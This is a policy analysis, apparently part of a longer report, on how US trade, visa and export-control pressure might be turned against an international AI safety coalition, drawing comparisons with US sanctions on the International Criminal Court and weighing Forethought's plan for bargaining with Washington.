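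In December 2025 the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X 120 million euros, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. On 16 December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on European services, according to Transport Topics. It named companies including DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reports that the threat extended to other countries with "an EU-style strategy", so members of an AI coalition outside Europe could also face retaliation.

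A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped design the laws, and four people from organisations that monitor hate speech and disinformation (Modern Ghana, *France slams US visa ban on European tech experts*). The bans were part of a wider visa policy. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) describes how the policy led some other foreign researchers to narrow or stop their work because they feared losing a visa. In July 2026 a federal judge suspended the policy as a probable violation of free speech, but this did not necessarily lift the five bans.

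President Trump has threatened tariffs over digital rules more often than he has imposed them. In June 2026 he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 24 July, a day after the EU fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, he announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows tariffs and other penalties against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unfair. He predicted a full reversal of the fines and a "substantial" tariff.

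The investigation does not seem to have begun. On 28 November an opinion article in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to open it. The US Trade Representative had proposed tariffs of up to 15 per cent on EU goods on 25 November, but these concern excess manufacturing capacity, as National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains.

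The US case against Brazil has gone further. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists it as covering digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation and other matters. The United States already has Section 301 measures in place against Brazil, and in November USTR proposed changes that include tariffs on some sugar and aircraft. It is hard to say how much of this is about digital rules.

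The December threats did not stop enforcement, since the EU fined Google seven months later, but they may have affected what the EU is willing to discuss. According to Townhall, the EU promised in its 2025 trade agreement with Washington not to let telecom companies charge American firms for network use. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that in April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed talks with the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act. ITIF considers the Act discriminatory and treats a Section 301 case as the next step if those talks fail.

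### Pax Silica and WAICO

The two superpowers have each formed a group of countries around AI. Unlike the coalition in the September call for control of frontier models, neither group exists mainly to limit what developers do.

| | Pax Silica | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Launched | December 2025 | July 2026 |
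| Size in November 2026 | 26 signatories | 37 members |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Stated purpose | Secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI | International cooperation and governance of AI |

By the latest count, in an editorial in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and the EU, and WAICO includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

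In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI that June. *Exclusive-US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) quotes its main demand, that signing the Pax Silica declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official said the aim was to stop countries from joining both Pax Silica and such an initiative, as Kazakhstan had. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether the text would change first. China's embassy said such actions would "only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* (2026).

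The draft never mentions China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft's wording is broad enough to cover groups with no connection to China. The United States could therefore use it against a coalition for AI safety.

Washington has not done so yet. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and all three signed another American declaration, the San Francisco Declaration, in November. It commits ten Pax Silica countries to protect AI supply chains and work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology (VOA, 2026). Australia and Singapore also agreed to keep talking to China about AI within days of signing it. Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs and signed the September call as well, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). But the call only asks governments to explore new institutions,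 and Washington might react differently to a treaty that kept American models off the market.

### The measures used against the Court, applied to AI

| Measure against the Court | Likely AI counterpart | Effect compared with the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral immunity agreements | Deals exempting American developers | Worse if a large market signs |
| Aid cuts and security pressure | Tariffs, chip licences and security pressure | Worse, though tariffs take longer |
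| Sanctions on judges and prosecutors | Visa bans or sanctions on regulators and inspectors | Worse if they block access to models |
| Loss of banking | Loss of an AI agency's accounts | Milder for national regulators |
| Loss of software | Loss of models, chips and cloud services | Much worse |
| Pressure to withdraw | Exclusion from Pax Silica | Worse |

An immunity agreement protected American suspects only in the country that signed it. A deal exempting American developers from the coalition's tests would likewise apply only in the signatory's market. If Barbados signed, a developer would still have to pass the tests to sell in Europe, and Barbados would benefit from them if the company sold the same model in both places. If the EU signed, American companies might have little reason to take the tests at all. Washington would therefore need far fewer signatures than the hundred or so it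 collected under George W. Bush.

The Bush administration's aid cuts over the ICC were small and spared NATO members. In a dispute over AI, European allies would probably be the main targets, and a tariff could affect most of what they sell to the United States. According to Brookings, Washington might also attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, restrict semiconductor imports on national security grounds, or use security ties to discourage countries from joining the coalition. Japan and South Korea would find the last threat especially hard to ignore because American forces help defend them.

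Tariffs at least give a coalition time to prepare. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and tariffs under Section 301 require an investigation first. USTR opened its excess-capacity cases in March 2026 and will not hold hearings on the proposed tariffs until late January 2027. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump could save time by reviving an old investigation into European digital taxes, and that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others.

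**Officials and inspectors.** A visa ban is much milder than the sanctions on the Court's judges, because it does not freeze a person's money or stop companies from serving them. But the president could declare another emergency and sanction AI inspectors the same way. American companies could then no longer provide services to a listed inspector, which might include access to the model the inspector was supposed to test. If it did, the company would have to choose between breaking American law and losing the coalition's market. Outside experts would probably be easier to intimidate than government staff, judging by the researchers who cut back their work over visas.

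Governments can pay their national regulators from their own treasuries, so losing a commercial bank would matter less to those regulators than to the Court. A new international agency would be as exposed as the Court unless a central bank held its money.

Losing access to software would be far more serious. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. Nothing suggests this export control was meant to punish foreign regulation, but it shows how quickly Washington can cut off access. The Court's Prosecutor losing his email account affected one office, while a similar cut-off of AI services could disrupt companies and hospitals across the coalition.

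A government that leaves the Court gains little except American goodwill. One that left an AI coalition might also get better access to chips and investment, so it would be more tempted to leave. The Court also keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before a member left, whereas an AI coalition would lose the departing country's market.

China has not retaliated against the Court as Russia and the United States have, but it might retaliate against a coalition that kept Chinese models off the market. It has already restricted critical minerals in its tariff war with Washington. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard, China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Such restrictions would quickly affect chip and battery makers in Europe, Japan and South Korea.

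### Who depends on whom

An AI coalition would have leverage the Court has never had, because a company that stays out of a member's market loses money. The Court can do little to a suspect who stays at home or visits only countries that won't arrest him. Governments could also use their own purchasing to favour suppliers that passed the coalition's tests. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings.

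The American AI industry also depends on foreign suppliers. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines that print advanced chips, the silicon wafers the chips are made from and much of the fast memory that AI processors need. Brookings advises them not to threaten to withhold these supplies, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The dependence may deter American retaliation even without a threat, since American officials already know about it.

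The dependence in the other direction is larger and easier to exploit at short notice. Noetra, Japan's main AI project for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The EU and its member governments have offered up to 10 billion euros for new AI data centres, while five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Owning the chips does not remove the risk. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Standard describes this as a measure against China, but Washington could impose similar restrictions on other countries.

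Timing makes this imbalance worse. The US government can cut off a model within days, while a Dutch ban on exporting chip-making machines would take much longer to hurt American companies. The coalition could respond fastest by closing its market, but it would then lose the same American services that the US was threatening to withhold.

The Court can also wait. It tried Rodrigo Duterte more than seven years after he withdrew the Philippines from the treaty, and the delay did not undo its case. But a rule meant to prevent harm from an AI model has to work before the company releases the model, or even before it uses the model privately. If tariff threats delayed the rule by a year, Washington would get much of what it wanted without imposing any tariffs.

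The Court and an AI coalition differ most in what they could achieve without their opponents. The Court can convict a militia leader from Darfur whether or not the United States belongs to it, and that conviction has value on its own. Safety tests for models sold in the coalition would also have some value on their own, because they could catch a model that helps people hack hospitals, even if companies elsewhere sold it untested. But a ban on building superintelligence would fail if one capable developer ignored it, because the danger would not stay in the developer's country. A coalition with the aims of LaForge and Orr could therefore survive American opposition much as the Court did for two decades, but one with the aims of ControlAI and Conjecture would have to change American and Chinese behaviour to achieve anything.

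### What the members could build in from the start

**Exempting non-members.** The Court's exemption for non-members accused of aggression eased one dispute with the United States but did not persuade it to join. An AI coalition that fully exempted non-member developers would be almost useless, because it would leave out most of the leading companies. Members could instead exempt what a developer does at home and test only what it sells to them. They would give up little that they could lawfully enforce, but they could do nothing about dangerous models that a company kept for its own use. The United States might still retaliate, since it already objects to European laws that cover only services offered in Europe.

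Most American complaints about European rules are about money, speech or competition. The coalition's members could avoid these subjects by limiting the agreement to tests of the most capable models and reports of serious incidents. They could also keep any fines out of their own budgets. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called an expected Google fine "a new revenue stream", and Townhall cites his remark as evidence that Europe regulates American companies to take their money.

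The Court's experience suggests that a narrow scope offers only limited protection against retaliation. The Court deals with four crimes and acts only when national courts fail to, yet the United States sanctioned it. Narrow rules would still be easier for companies to accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already promised, in the Paris declaration of November 2026, to let independent experts evaluate their systems. But a narrow agreement would not cover smaller models or everyday harms.

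**Independent payments and computing.** The Court had to replace its software and look for a safe bank while already under pressure from sanctions. An AI agency could open an account at a central bank and run its own servers from its first day. This would cost more than commercial services but should be affordable. The agency would still need developers' cooperation to test models they do not release for download.

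Protecting the members' whole economies would be far more expensive. Brookings estimates that a joint effort limited to AI for industry and robotics would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The EU's first new large data centres will not open until about mid-2028. Brookings also suggests some cheaper precautions, including stockpiling advanced chips and using software that can move between cloud providers. Members could keep copies of Chinese models that anyone can download, which nobody could take back in a crisis, but they would first have to check that the models were safe.

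Under Bush, each country that refused an immunity agreement with the US lost its aid separately. The EU has spent more than a year discussing whether to use its blocking statute to protect the Court. Members of an AI coalition could agree in advance to respond jointly to a tariff on any one of them and to compensate the country it hurt. A 2023 EU law allows joint trade measures of this kind when another country uses economic pressure against an EU member.

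Such a promise would expose every member to disputes it had not started, which could put off countries that depend heavily on the United States. If each member had a veto over the response, Washington could block it by winning over just one of them. Partly for this reason, Brookings recommends supermajority voting for its proposed industrial coalition. Its proposal would also tie access to shared computing and public contracts to continued contributions, so that members who left would lose both. An AI safety coalition could copy both ideas if it had something worth sharing.

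The Court's members cannot quickly give up its jurisdiction under American pressure, because seven eighths of them would have to ratify the change. An AI agreement needs a faster way to amend its technical rules, because a threshold based on training computation may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. Members could make it hard to change whom the agreement covers but let a two-thirds majority update the tests and thresholds. Under pressure, the same majority could still raise the thresholds until the agreement covered almost no models. Requiring published technical reasons for each change would make this more obvious but would not prevent it.

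### The case for bargaining with Washington

Some writers think middle powers would do better to bargain with the United States than to regulate its companies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan based on the assumption that American companies will probably build superintelligence first. Under the plan, middle powers would help the United States compete with China in exchange for guaranteed access to the best American models. They could host data centres, invest in the leading companies and support American foreign policy. Forethought advises them against developing their own frontier models, because they would struggle to catch up.

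The post's proposal is less friendly to Washington than that summary suggests. The post argues that the middle powers need a believable alternative, so they should be prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the United States refuses them access. It adds that they might later demand switches that could disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. The post admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider.

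The plan deserves serious attention because it starts from what middle powers have to offer. Anton Leicht's objection to the middle-power treaty is that Washington would never let another country dictate its AI policy. Gideon Rachman makes a related point in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent". The Tribune's opinion article takes the milder position that India could use the competition between Washington and Beijing to influence how they define AI incidents and dangerous capabilities.

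Even if the coalition bargained for access to American models, it would still depend on the United States to keep its promise. Washington showed in June that it could withdraw models from foreign users at short notice. Forethought's plan depends on a threat to switch to China, but the United States might not believe that threat from Japan or Germany, because switching would almost certainly endanger their own defence.

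Members of a coalition could still bargain, because a common test and a large shared market would give them something to offer. According to Brookings, middle powers can work within Pax Silica on supply chains while building independent capacity. The coalition could, for example, accept tests by a qualified American institute in return for a promise of continued access to models. This would reduce the risk of retaliation, but the coalition would have to trust an institute that answers to the government it was bargaining with.

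The choice also depends on which danger a government fears most. Guaranteed access to American models would help a government that mainly fears falling behind, but it would give very little protection to one that fears the companies will lose control of those models. Forethought partly recognises this in its own plan, which says that middle powers should demand a slowdown if the United States seems about to dominate everyone else, and should press their demands early because their leverage will shrink as American AI improves.
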